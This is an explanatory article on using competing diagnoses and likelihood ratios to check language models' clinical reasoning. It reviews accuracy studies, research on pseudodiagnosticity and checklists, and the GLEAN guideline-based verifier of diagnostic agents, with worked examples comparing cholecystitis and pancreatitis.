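# Using Competing Diagnoses to Check the Clinical Reasoning of Language Models

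## Diagnosis as a choice between explanations, and how language models perform at it

Differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and the work of telling them apart. Doctors usually have to infer a disease from indirect evidence, such as a cough, a shadow on an X-ray or an odd blood count, and most such findings fit several diseases. A diagnosis is therefore a choice between explanations, and one way to check it is to see whether another condition explains the findings better. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now diagnose patients from written case notes, in many tests more accurately than physicians. They still misdiagnose some patients, and their diagnoses can be checked in the same way.

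*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on a diagnostic system that Microsoft built, describes a patient who has been falling for months. The patient has weak legs, bruises easily, has bleeding gums and has lost teeth. Several diagnoses are possible. A nerve disorder would explain the weak legs and the falls, but not the gums. Leukemia would explain the bruising and the bleeding. The patient once had gastric bypass surgery, which reduces the absorption of nutrients, so a lack of vitamin B12 might have damaged the nerves. The patient also eats little fruit, and scurvy, which is caused by vitamin C deficiency, would account for nearly all the symptoms.

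A discriminating finding is much more probable under one diagnosis than under its competitor, a difference doctors express as a likelihood ratio. A blood count would usually reveal leukemia, and a B12 level would help confirm or rule out B12 deficiency. Another examination of the legs would add little, because weak legs fit most of the candidate diagnoses. In this case, the discriminating finding was the level of vitamin C in the blood, which confirmed scurvy.

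The predicted diagnosis is the condition that a model names as its conclusion. A competing diagnosis is any other condition put forward to explain the same findings, and it is a true alternative if it has a real chance of being correct for this patient. Leukemia is also a must-not-miss diagnosis, a condition so dangerous if overlooked that the doctor must exclude it even when it is improbable. Clinical practice guidelines, in which medical bodies set out how to recognize, investigate and treat a condition, often list the other conditions to exclude.

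OpenAI's GPT-5 worked on the scurvy case alone as a diagnostic agent, a model that requests tests in steps and receives each result before choosing the next. It focused early on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests for it, and finally blamed a mixture of contributing factors, missing the real cause. Doctors call this kind of error premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is also a diagnostic agent, but in it one model plays five doctors, one of whom must argue against the favored diagnosis.

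An objector of that kind works within the diagnostic process, whereas a verifier is a separate system that judges whether another system's output is correct. The verifier has to do this without knowing the right answer, which is difficult. A differential check can help by scoring the model's reasoning or the patient's findings against competing diagnoses as well as the predicted one. How much such a check could add depends first on how often models are wrong, and in what way.

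### How often models reach the right diagnosis

On hard published cases, the best systems perform much better than generalist doctors. MAI-DxO solved about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 36% for physicians who could look things up, according to 凤凰网. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists. In practice, a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist, so the 36% is a poor measure of how well doctors do in their everyday work.

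*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports a broader comparison of OpenAI's o1 series with several groups of physicians. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two attending physicians wrote a differential diagnosis from the same record, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, and one physician had nearly matched it by admission.

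The task was narrower than some headlines implied. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that the study tested blinded second opinions, not real-time decision-making. The result was also weaker on must-not-miss diagnoses. In a separate set of teaching cases, the earlier o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses at triage, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors listed.

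The o1 models date from 2024, and newer models do better on at least some tests. On the benchmark *KlinikeBench* (September 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each got 90.7% of diagnoses right, while the average across all 31 models was 73.6%. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (September 2026), a primary-care comparison, graded the whole plan of investigation on a 100-point scale. Claude Opus scored 90.3 and physicians scored 66.9. Graders rated 4.7% of Opus's cases and 20.7% of the physicians' cases as poor or very poor.

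Models score much lower on real hospital notes. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses about 25,000 notes from an emergency department, including their gaps and clutter. The best of eight models, GPT-5.2 Thinking, matched the recorded final diagnosis in 39.9% of cases. This is a strict test because it requires the exact billing code, and a model can identify the patient's problem but pick a neighboring code. Still, accepting any code in the right clinical category raised the figure only to 45.1%.

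Diagnostic agents also do not reliably improve as a case goes on. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) compared each model's diagnosis in the first round of a case with its diagnosis in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight wrong first diagnoses and abandoned three of twelve right ones, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of nine and abandoned six of ten. These figures are rough because there were about 20 cases per model. A verifier that checks only the final answer would miss any better diagnosis that came earlier.

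### Why models seem to fail at the differential

One much-quoted study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. Each case unfolds in stages, with select-all-that-apply questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. On the differential diagnosis questions, the failure rate often exceeded 80%.

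Much of the contrast between the two figures comes from the scoring, so models that can name the disease may know more about what else it might have been than the figures suggest. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question offers ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85^10, or about 0.20, so it would fail about 80% of such questions.

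In the paper's regression on question-level accuracy, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on final-diagnosis questions than on the reference category, and 8 points lower on differential questions. This 21-point gap shows a real weakness, and the differential was the models' weakest stage overall, but the gap is far smaller than the one between "over 90% right" and "over 80% wrong".

All-or-nothing scoring also treats two errors the same, though they matter very differently to a patient. A list fails if it omits the true disease, but also if it is perfect except for one superfluous condition. Rao and colleagues interpret the result as premature closure, in which models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians would stay uncertain. The failure rate can't establish whether they are right, because overlong lists would fail too. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings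 off. No clinicians took the test, so it is unknown how many doctors would fail under the same rule.

Brodeur and colleagues scored differentials in a way that comes closer to what a differential check needs. On 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Its first choice was therefore wrong in 48% of cases, and in about 55% of those the correct diagnosis was lower on the list. Coverage is the share of wrong predictions for which the correct diagnosis is among the competing diagnoses checked, so a verifier that took its competing diagnoses from the model's own list would have had about 55% coverage. For the remaining errors, it could at best have noticed that the predicted diagnosis fitted badly. These were very hard cases and an old model, so the 55% shouldn't be carried over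 to current systems, but even with a better model, the verifier can't compare the prediction with a correct diagnosis that isn't on the list.

### Wrong conclusions, and right ones badly reasoned

A check can test for two faults. The first is a wrong conclusion, as when the patient has scurvy and the model diagnoses a nerve disease. This can harm the patient directly. The second is a right conclusion reached by bad reasoning, where the patient does have the disease but the stated grounds don't support the diagnosis. This does no immediate damage, but it gives the doctor a false account of the case and little reason to trust the model with the next patient.

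A verifier that reads a model's reasoning can use flaws in the argument as a warning if bad reasoning usually comes with a wrong diagnosis. But if models often reach the right diagnosis by bad arguments, the verifier will reject many correct diagnoses, and its verdicts will be little help in identifying the wrong ones.

The best-known evidence that models can diagnose correctly but reason incorrectly comes from a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave models patients' symptoms and asked for a yes or no on whether each patient had rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints. The best model was right about 95% of the time, but specialists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. In one rejected explanation, for a 45-year-old woman with pain in her wrist and finger joints, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited pain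 that worsened with activity and eased with rest as evidence of rheumatoid arthritis. The researchers' prompt had described the opposite pattern as typical of the disease.

The evidence for the main contrast is weak, though. Of the 160 patients in the dataset, 85% had the disease, so a program that answered "yes" every time would score about 85%. The specialists judged reasoning for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without, so one patient changes a result by ten percentage points. The prompt that produced the explanations already contained the diagnosis and a list of factors to discuss, so the specialists graded a requested justification of that diagnosis, which may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

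A much larger study suggests the opposite. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on patient records, including scans and laboratory results, from a large public hospital in South Africa. Pairs of specialists had worked out reference diagnoses for 300 of these patients. A jury of three language models then scored the diagnosis and the reasoning in each output separately, from 1 to 5. Over 3,033 case-model pairs, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they ranked the outputs identically. The two scores never differed by three points or more. The researchers concluded that this rules out superficial pattern-matching.

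That conclusion goes too far. The same jury gave both scores, and it saw the model's output and the reference answer but not the patient's record, so it could not check whether the cited findings were in the record or whether they were evidence for what the model claimed. A juror that sees a correct diagnosis may well score the argument for it generously, and this alone would raise the correlation.

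Part of the disagreement probably comes from the type of question asked. A yes-or-no question about one disease is easy to get right for poor reasons, particularly when most of the patients have it. An open question about an inpatient has hundreds of possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom leads to the correct one. If so, the South African result is the better guide to open-ended diagnosis, though the true link is likely weaker than 0.85.

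Mehandru and colleagues offer some independent support for a link between sound reasoning and correct diagnosis. They gave models 194 emergency cases in steps, each with a short list of possible diagnoses, and had physicians score how much each new piece of evidence should raise or lower the likelihood of each diagnosis. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases. When the researchers added the physicians' explanation of the current step, which contained no new facts about the patient, the figure rose to 85.6%. Better reasoning seems to have produced better conclusions, although the explanations may also have hinted at the answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis after moving its estimates the wrong way at intermediate steps, so this fault does occur in fairly recent models.

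A model can also reach the correct diagnosis after an incomplete investigation. In *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but completed the required clinical actions in only 44.1%, and it passed 29.4% under a strict score that requires a full assessment. This gap is a problem for a differential check, because a test that nobody ordered can't count for or against a competing diagnosis.

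Bad reasoning is also harder to measure than a wrong conclusion, because experts disagree about it. Two emergency physicians in the *ER-Reason* study gave the same score to a piece of evidence only 52.6% of the time. The reference diagnosis used to identify a wrong conclusion can also be mistaken. Bassett and colleagues sent 20 cases in which the models and the specialist panels disagreed most to their most senior physicians. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels when measured against the senior physicians' diagnoses.

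## Why a finding supports a diagnosis only in comparison with a rival

A finding such as the scurvy patient's weak legs can fit a diagnosis well but be little evidence for it, because it also fits competing diagnoses. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies how much a finding favors one diagnosis over another.

For a diagnosis A, the theorem is:

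P(A | finding) = P(finding | A) × P(A) / P(finding)

Here P(A) is the probability of A before the finding, and P(A | finding) is its probability afterwards. The same equation holds for a competing diagnosis B. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(finding), which is the same in both, and leaves the odds form:

P(A | finding) / P(B | finding) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)]

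The odds after the finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi, 2009) explains that a ratio above 1 favors A, a ratio below 1 favors B, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. A finding that is rare in A can still be strong evidence for A if it is even rarer in B. Strong evidence for A may still leave A improbable, because A may have been much less likely than B before the finding.

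### Cholecystitis against pancreatitis, and against migraine

Suppose a patient has pain in the upper abdomen. The predicted diagnosis is cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), and the main competing diagnosis is pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The odds start at 5:3 in favor of cholecystitis, or about 1.67.

The patient's pain comes with vomiting, which occurs in 80% of cholecystitis cases and 85% of pancreatitis cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, which lowers the odds to about 1.57. Although vomiting fits cholecystitis very well, it barely helps the doctor choose between the two diagnoses. Then a blood test shows lipase, an enzyme made by the pancreas, at more than three times the normal limit. This occurs in 5% of cholecystitis cases and 90% of pancreatitis cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.056, and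 the odds fall to about 0.09, which favors pancreatitis by roughly 11 to 1.

A lipase below that threshold would have been evidence too. The ratio would have been 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the odds would have risen to about 15 to 1 in favor of cholecystitis.

Suppose the check had used migraine as the competing diagnosis. Migraine often causes vomiting but rarely causes abdominal pain in adults, so the odds start at 50 to 1 against it.

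| | Cholecystitis against pancreatitis | Cholecystitis against migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1.67 | 50 |
| Ratio for pain with vomiting | 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 | 0.80/0.02 = 40 |
| Odds after pain with vomiting | 1.57 | 2,000 |
| Ratio for high lipase | 0.05/0.90 = 0.056 | 0.05/0.01 = 5 |
| Odds after high lipase | 0.09 | 10,000 |

The lipase result is strong evidence against cholecystitis when the rival is pancreatitis, but it favors cholecystitis when the rival is migraine. Cholecystitis ends up ahead of migraine by 10,000 to 1 and is still probably the wrong diagnosis, so beating a weak competitor is almost worthless as a check. The competitor has to be a plausible alternative, and the other conditions in the same disease cohort are an obvious place to look.

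Published likelihood ratios usually compare patients who have a disease with everyone else in the study, who came to the clinic for many different reasons. A symptom can help distinguish the disease from that mixed group without helping to distinguish it from the one condition the doctor is worried about.

Moosapour, Raza and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, apply likelihood ratios to a young woman with frequent, burning urination. They start with a 12% probability of a urinary tract infection and multiply the odds by 1.5 for the burning, 1.8 for the frequency, 3.1 for the absence of vaginal discharge and 4 for her belief that an earlier infection has come back. This raises the probability to 81%. They warn that the multiplication works only if the findings are independent. The woman presumably recognized the infection by the burning and the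 frequency, so her belief partly repeats them, and 81% is probably too high. A verifier that counted related symptoms as independent evidence would be overconfident for the same reason.

With more than two candidate diagnoses, it helps to consider all their probabilities together. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) measures the uncertainty in a differential diagnosis as entropy, in bits. Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. If a new finding raises one of them to 70% and cuts the others to 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, a gain of 0.64 bits of information.

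A rare finding helps to separate the candidates only if it is rarer under some than under others. Willis also argues that rare findings tend to be the most informative, because an observation with a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits of surprise, but a finding that is equally rare under every candidate is just as surprising and leaves the odds unchanged. Reducing entropy is also the wrong goal for a check. A verifier should look for a result that lowers the favorite from 70% back to 25%, level with three others, even though this increases the uncertainty by 0.64 bits.

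### Collecting evidence about one hypothesis

People often ask how well the evidence fits one hypothesis but forget to ask how well it fits the other. Psychologists call this pseudodiagnosticity. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues asked 167 students to imagine they were divers who had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle (*The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, 1981). The pot came from one of two islands, and the students could uncover two figures about how common these features were on each island.

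On Coral Island, 61% of pots had wide mouths and 52% had curved handles. On Shell Island, the figures were 66% and 58%, so both features favored Shell Island. But a student who uncovered only the Coral Island figures would probably choose Coral Island.

On the fourth pot, 67% of the control group still uncovered pairs of figures that could not form a likelihood ratio, and all of them went on to name an island. The students learned after each pot whether they had been right, which could entrench the mistake. On the third pot, 41 control students chose useless figures but happened to name the right island, and all 41 chose useless figures again on the fourth. Seeing the comparison helped. A second group had to uncover a third figure each time, which always completed a ratio. The share of this group choosing a pair that could form a ratio rose from 26% on the first pot to 71% on the fourth,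 compared with 20% to 33% in the control group.

Kern and Doherty found the same tendency in advanced medical students who had to choose between two diseases. In *JAMA* in 1985, Wolf, Gruppen and Billi turned the principle into practical advice, which they called the competing-hypotheses heuristic. A doctor who knows how often a symptom occurs in one disease should find out how often it occurs in the other before moving on to another symptom. The only arithmetic needed is seeing which number is larger.

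Crupi and colleagues accept Bayes' theorem but argue that psychologists applied it wrongly to the task and so misjudged the participants. In the standard version, a patient has two symptoms and one of two unnamed diseases. The participant learns how often the first symptom occurs in disease A and may ask for one more figure. On the usual reading, the only useful figure is how often the same symptom occurs in disease B, because no other figure completes a ratio between the two diseases. But the participant's aim is to pick the right disease, and someone who knows nothing about a hidden figure can still make a reasonable guess at it, so other figures can also change the choice.

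A simple calculation supports their point. Assume that the diseases start out equally likely, that the symptoms are independent, and that each hidden figure is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose the first symptom occurs in 84% of patients with disease A, the figure that Kern and Doherty used. A participant who picks disease A will then be right about 63% of the time. Asking how often the first symptom occurs in disease B adds only about 1 percentage point, because the answer changes the choice only if it is above 84%. Asking how often the second symptom occurs in disease A, the supposedly worthless question, adds more than 5 points.

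If the first figure is 35% instead, the order reverses, with the question about disease B worth about 7 points and the one about disease A about 3. People's choices follow the same pattern. They tend to ask about disease A when the first figure is high, but in an experiment where it was 35%, most asked how often the same symptom occurred in disease B.

Doherty and two colleagues replied in 2010 with a new analysis in which the usual choice still counts as a mistake. Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, respond that this reply no longer defends the original argument. The dispute is about which question to ask when most of the figures are missing. It does not affect the odds formula, which is the part a differential check relies on.

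The defense of the participants also depends on their ignorance, since the diseases they were given had no names. A doctor comparing cholecystitis with pancreatitis has a fair idea of how often each causes vomiting, and a verifier can look up or estimate the figures. Once both figures are available, there is no good reason to use one and ignore the other. Crupi and colleagues say that their argument doesn't show that people judge evidence well. Moosapour and colleagues, drawing on other studies, report that the most common reasoning error among medical students and novice physicians is to support a diagnosis with findings that don't distinguish it from its rivals.

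### What happens when clinicians have to consider alternatives

In practice, doctors mostly look for confirmation. Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues recorded 16 physicians at a Brazilian hospital during appointments and discussions with colleagues, and interviewed some of them (*Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality*, 2010). Once the physicians had a hypothesis, they sought evidence for it. When a finding contradicted it, they first tried to explain the finding away and considered other diagnoses only if that failed. One surgeon disregarded a patient's leg cramps because they did not fit the hypothesis. A pediatrician said that doctors who thought about differential diagnosis all day would never finish their clinics.

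The contradictions always came from patients or colleagues, and the physicians found their colleagues' objections harder to dismiss. The study was small, took place at one hospital, and focused on complex cases, but it gives some reason to think that an objection from someone else is more effective than advice to doubt oneself.

An experiment by Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, supports this, with a large qualification. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Students who only gave a diagnosis were right 49% of the time. Those who also had to list and rank the alternatives they considered were right 53% of the time, which was not a significant improvement.

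Other students received a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses as well. When the list included the true disease, they were right 75% of the time. When it did not, they were right 43% of the time, slightly but not significantly worse than with no list. On these averages, a list would need to include the true disease in only about one case in five to match the accuracy of about 49% without a list (0.19 × 75% + 0.81 × 43% ≈ 49%). But the benefit came entirely from the cases in which the list included the true disease. The students' confidence rose by about ten points on a 100-point scale whether or not the list included it, so a list without the true disease made them more confident but not more accurate.

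Other results on checklists are mixed. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, found no significant difference between those who used differential diagnosis checklists and those who didn't (p = 0.56). *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four checklist studies. Two in cardiology reported better accuracy, one in emergency care concluded that checklists could prevent errors, and one that used a list of symptoms found no difference from usual care. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* also cites successes in cardiology, where clinicians used checklists to review a diagnosis they had already made. Some of these are probably the same studies that the review included, so they shouldn't be counted twice.

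Structured reflection demands more than a checklist because the doctor has to make the comparison in full. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, participants gave a first diagnosis and listed alternatives. After seeing more information about the patient, they noted which findings fitted each diagnosis, which did not, and what else they would have expected to see if it were correct. Then they ranked the diagnoses. This process amounts to an informal likelihood ratio, and listing the expected findings brings in absent ones, which are easy to overlook. The researchers concluded that the analysis helped experienced physicians, but the new information could by itself have improved the final diagnoses, so the benefit can't all be attributed to reflection. Kämmer and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that reflection may reduce errors at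 least in difficult cases.

Timing might matter too, since a doctor who hears alternatives early has had less time to commit to a diagnosis. In three earlier studies, family physicians were more accurate when they were given suggested diagnoses at the start of a consultation. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) investigated why, and mostly found no effect. In the first experiment, 194 physicians gave an initial diagnosis, read a list of suggestions in one of two cases, and then received ambiguous new information. They changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with suggestions and 46.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

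In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request further information designed to be neutral. After seeing a list of suggestions, they unexpectedly rated this information as more supportive of their own first diagnosis, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The list usually included that diagnosis, and seeing it there may have reassured them.

To test this, the researchers gave a new group of physicians the same lists with the most likely diagnosis removed. Among physicians who had started with that diagnosis, 18.9% changed their minds, compared with 9.4% of those whose list had included it. But 18.0% of physicians with no list also changed their minds, so the edited list did no better than having no list.

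These experiments are a weak test of whether suggestions prevent errors. They counted changes of mind rather than correct diagnoses, and with neutral information, keeping the first diagnosis was often reasonable. The physicians were also only moderately certain initially, so there was little overconfidence to correct. Across all three experiments, initial certainty best predicted behavior. More certain physicians changed their diagnosis less often and, in the two experiments that measured information requests, asked for less information.

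LeBlanc (2000) found that once clinicians had interpreted a patient's features with one diagnosis in mind, suggesting a competing diagnosis did not lead them to reinterpret those features. None of these experiments tested language models, which may respond differently. But if a verifier behaves at all like a clinician, it would be safer for it to record the findings before it sees the predicted diagnosis, and then score them separately against each candidate. Only showing it a list of alternatives might have no effect, or might even make it more confident in the prediction.

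### Scores that rate one diagnosis alone

A computer can also score how well a diagnosis fits a patient without comparing it with anything. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested one such score. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the description of a case followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and measured how predictable the model found the name of each candidate diagnosis. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a name d has N tokens x₁ to x_N, and c is the case description, the score is:

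PPL(d | c) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A lower score means the model assigned the name a higher probability. The researchers scored the lists of ten diagnoses that three older models (GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2) had produced for 392 published case reports. Physicians had already marked which diagnoses were correct.

The correct diagnoses tended to score better, with a median of 43.3 against 133.3 for the wrong ones (lower is better). The area under the curve was 0.666, which means that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. Within a single list, the correct diagnosis beat the average wrong score in 88% to 91% of cases, but a few very implausible candidates had enormous scores that pulled the average up. The correct diagnosis beat the median wrong diagnosis in 68% to 74% of cases, and the best-scoring wrong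 diagnosis in only about 24%.

The score carries some information, since picking one of ten candidates at random would succeed only about 10% of the time. But a verifier has to handle the strongest wrong candidate, and the score failed against it in about three out of four cases. The high success rate against the average has the same flaw as the migraine comparison, in which a diagnosis looks good because its competitors are poor.

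One reason for the failure is that the score depends on the wording of a diagnosis as well as on the patient. In one case, pancreatic cancer had spread to soft tissue. The case report's own name for the condition scored 12.2, while GPT-4's "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma", which the physicians also accepted as correct, scored 9.0. A familiar phrase can also score well for almost any patient. The scoring model is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might do better. But this model's training data may have included some of the published cases, which would have inflated the results.

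Hirosawa and colleagues suggest that future work could account for how probable the name of a diagnosis is without the case. This should help because, by Bayes' theorem, dividing P(diagnosis | case) by P(diagnosis) gives P(case | diagnosis) / P(case). Dividing the result for one diagnosis by the result for another cancels P(case) and leaves the likelihood ratio between them. The calculation would have to use the probability of the whole name rather than the average per token, and different names for the same disease would still need to be combined. Hirosawa and colleagues did not test this correction, so it is unknown how much better it would do against the strongest wrong candidate.

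## How a differential check works inside a verifier of diagnostic agents

An automated differential check needs a record of the evidence, a source of competing diagnoses, a way to score each one, and a rule for turning the scores into a verdict. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called GLEAN that has all of these parts. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper under the title *GLEAN*.

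### The agent's record of a case

GLEAN checks agents that work in a simulated emergency department. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues built the simulation from a Boston hospital's records for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024). The agent starts with the history of the patient's illness and writes out its reasoning before each request for a physical examination, laboratory test or scan. The simulation returns what the hospital recorded. The researchers kept the radiologists' descriptions of each scan but removed their conclusions, which often named the disease.

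All 2,400 patients had abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall). Hager and colleagues excluded anyone who had more than one of the four. Zhang and colleagues left out appendicitis, which had been the easiest for models to diagnose.

A trajectory is the record of a finished case. Each step t has an observation oₜ, such as a blood result, and an action aₜ, which includes the agent's reasoning. GLEAN uses the whole trajectory to estimate the probability that the final diagnosis is correct.

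### Rating each step against a guideline

The method starts from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Let Z = 1 if the predicted diagnosis is correct and Z = 0 if it is wrong, and let pₜ be the probability that it is correct given the first t steps. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

log[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] = log[pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁)] + log[P(oₜ, aₜ | Z = 1, earlier steps) / P(oₜ, aₜ | Z = 0, earlier steps)]

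The last term is the log likelihood ratio for the evidence from step t. Like most published likelihood ratios, this ratio compares the diagnosis with all the alternatives combined.

Nobody can calculate how probable a whole scan report and a paragraph of reasoning are, so GLEAN uses a rating instead. It searches a public collection of clinical guidelines for one whose title matches the predicted diagnosis. A language model acting as judge then reads the guideline, the earlier steps and the current step. It has to answer YES or NO to whether the current step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The rating comes from the probabilities the model gives to the two answers:

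s = P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)]

Under the prompt, the judge must answer NO if a step is unsupported, premature or skips a required check. The rating therefore reflects both how well the findings fit the disease and how well the agent behaved. If an agent orders a scan too early, the step may score badly even if the findings fit the disease perfectly. That makes sense for grading an agent, but the rating is only loosely related to a likelihood.

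The guideline text makes the judge's ratings better at predicting whether a diagnosis is correct. Zhang and colleagues had the judge rate 5,000 partial trajectories. With a guideline, the accumulated ratings separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones, and the log odds of being correct rose almost linearly with the score (R² = 0.943). Without one, there was no significant separation. In a separate test of a simple version of GLEAN, the area under the curve was 0.63 with an empty guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the full text.

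### From ratings to a probability

A single guideline may be a poor match, so the main version of GLEAN uses three. For each step, it keeps the lowest of the three ratings and their average. For the smaller of the two agents in the study, the lowest rating alone gives an area under the curve of 0.911, and adding the average raises it only to 0.914. A clear violation of one relevant guideline seems to be more informative than general agreement with all three.

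GLEAN then converts the ratings to log odds and adds them up, giving earlier steps less weight:

S = Σ βᵀ⁻ᵗ × log[sₜ / (1 − sₜ)]

T is the number of steps, and β is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one after it. Agents have little information at the start of a case, so early ratings are noisy and are discounted. But the discount also reduces the weight of discriminating findings that arrive early. A decisive blood test three steps before the end counts for an eighth of its full value. Values of β from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results.

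The sum S isn't yet a probability. A calibrator converts it into one with logistic regression:

p = σ(w · S + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S has two components here, one for the lowest ratings and one for the averages. The researchers estimated the weights w and the constant b from 100 trajectories whose diagnoses they knew to be right or wrong. Because 100 examples leave some doubt about the best values, GLEAN draws 2,000 plausible sets of values and averages the probabilities they produce.

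Calibration changed the probabilities a lot but barely changed the ranking of cases. In the single-guideline version, it cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, from 0.22 to 0.04. But the calibration doesn't transfer fully between agents. When the larger model verified the smaller one's diagnoses, it ranked them well, but its calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.04 when the smaller model verified its own. A hospital that changed its diagnostic agent would probably have to collect new labeled cases to recalibrate the verifier.

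### How competing diagnoses change the verdict

GLEAN looks for more evidence only when its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of p, exceeds 0.5. The paper does not specify the units of entropy. The check applies to probabilities between about 20% and 80% if the entropy is in natural units, or between about 11% and 89% if it is in bits. Either way, a wrong diagnosis that GLEAN rates as 90% likely to be correct never undergoes a differential check.

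For an uncertain case, GLEAN first retrieves one more guideline for the predicted diagnosis, a step called guideline expansion. It then runs the differential check with guidelines for two competing diagnoses. It picks the competing diagnoses at random from those the agent gave to patients with the same disease, on the assumption that these are likely to be real competitors.

The judge rates every step against the competing guidelines with the same question. Let s⁻ be the higher of the two competing ratings for a step. GLEAN corrects each original rating s as follows:

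log[s_new / (1 − s_new)] = log[s / (1 − s)] − α × log[s⁻ / (1 − s⁻)]

The verifier then adds up the corrected ratings and puts the total through the same calibrator. The factor α sets how much the competitor counts. With α = 0 the competitor has no effect, and with α = 1 a tie would cancel all the support from that step. Zhang and colleagues use 0.2, so a tie removes only a fifth of the support.

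The patient in the earlier example has upper abdominal pain and high lipase. The agent diagnoses cholecystitis, and one of the competing diagnoses is pancreatitis. The ratings below are illustrative, and to keep the arithmetic short, the example uses one guideline per disease and no guideline expansion.

| Step | Weight | Cholecystitis rating | Pancreatitis rating | Corrected cholecystitis rating |
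|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of pain and vomiting; agent requests an examination | 1/8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Tender upper abdomen; agent requests blood tests | 1/4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| High lipase; agent requests an ultrasound | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Gallstones on the ultrasound; agent diagnoses cholecystitis | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Before the check, cholecystitis scores above 0.5 at every step, and S is 1.91. Suppose the calibrator has w = 1 and b = −1. The probability that the diagnosis is correct is then σ(0.91), or 71%, which is uncertain enough to trigger the differential check. Pancreatitis ties with cholecystitis at three steps and does much better on the lipase result, with a sum of 2.80. The corrected S is 1.91 − 0.2 × 2.80 = 1.35, which lowers the probability to 59%.

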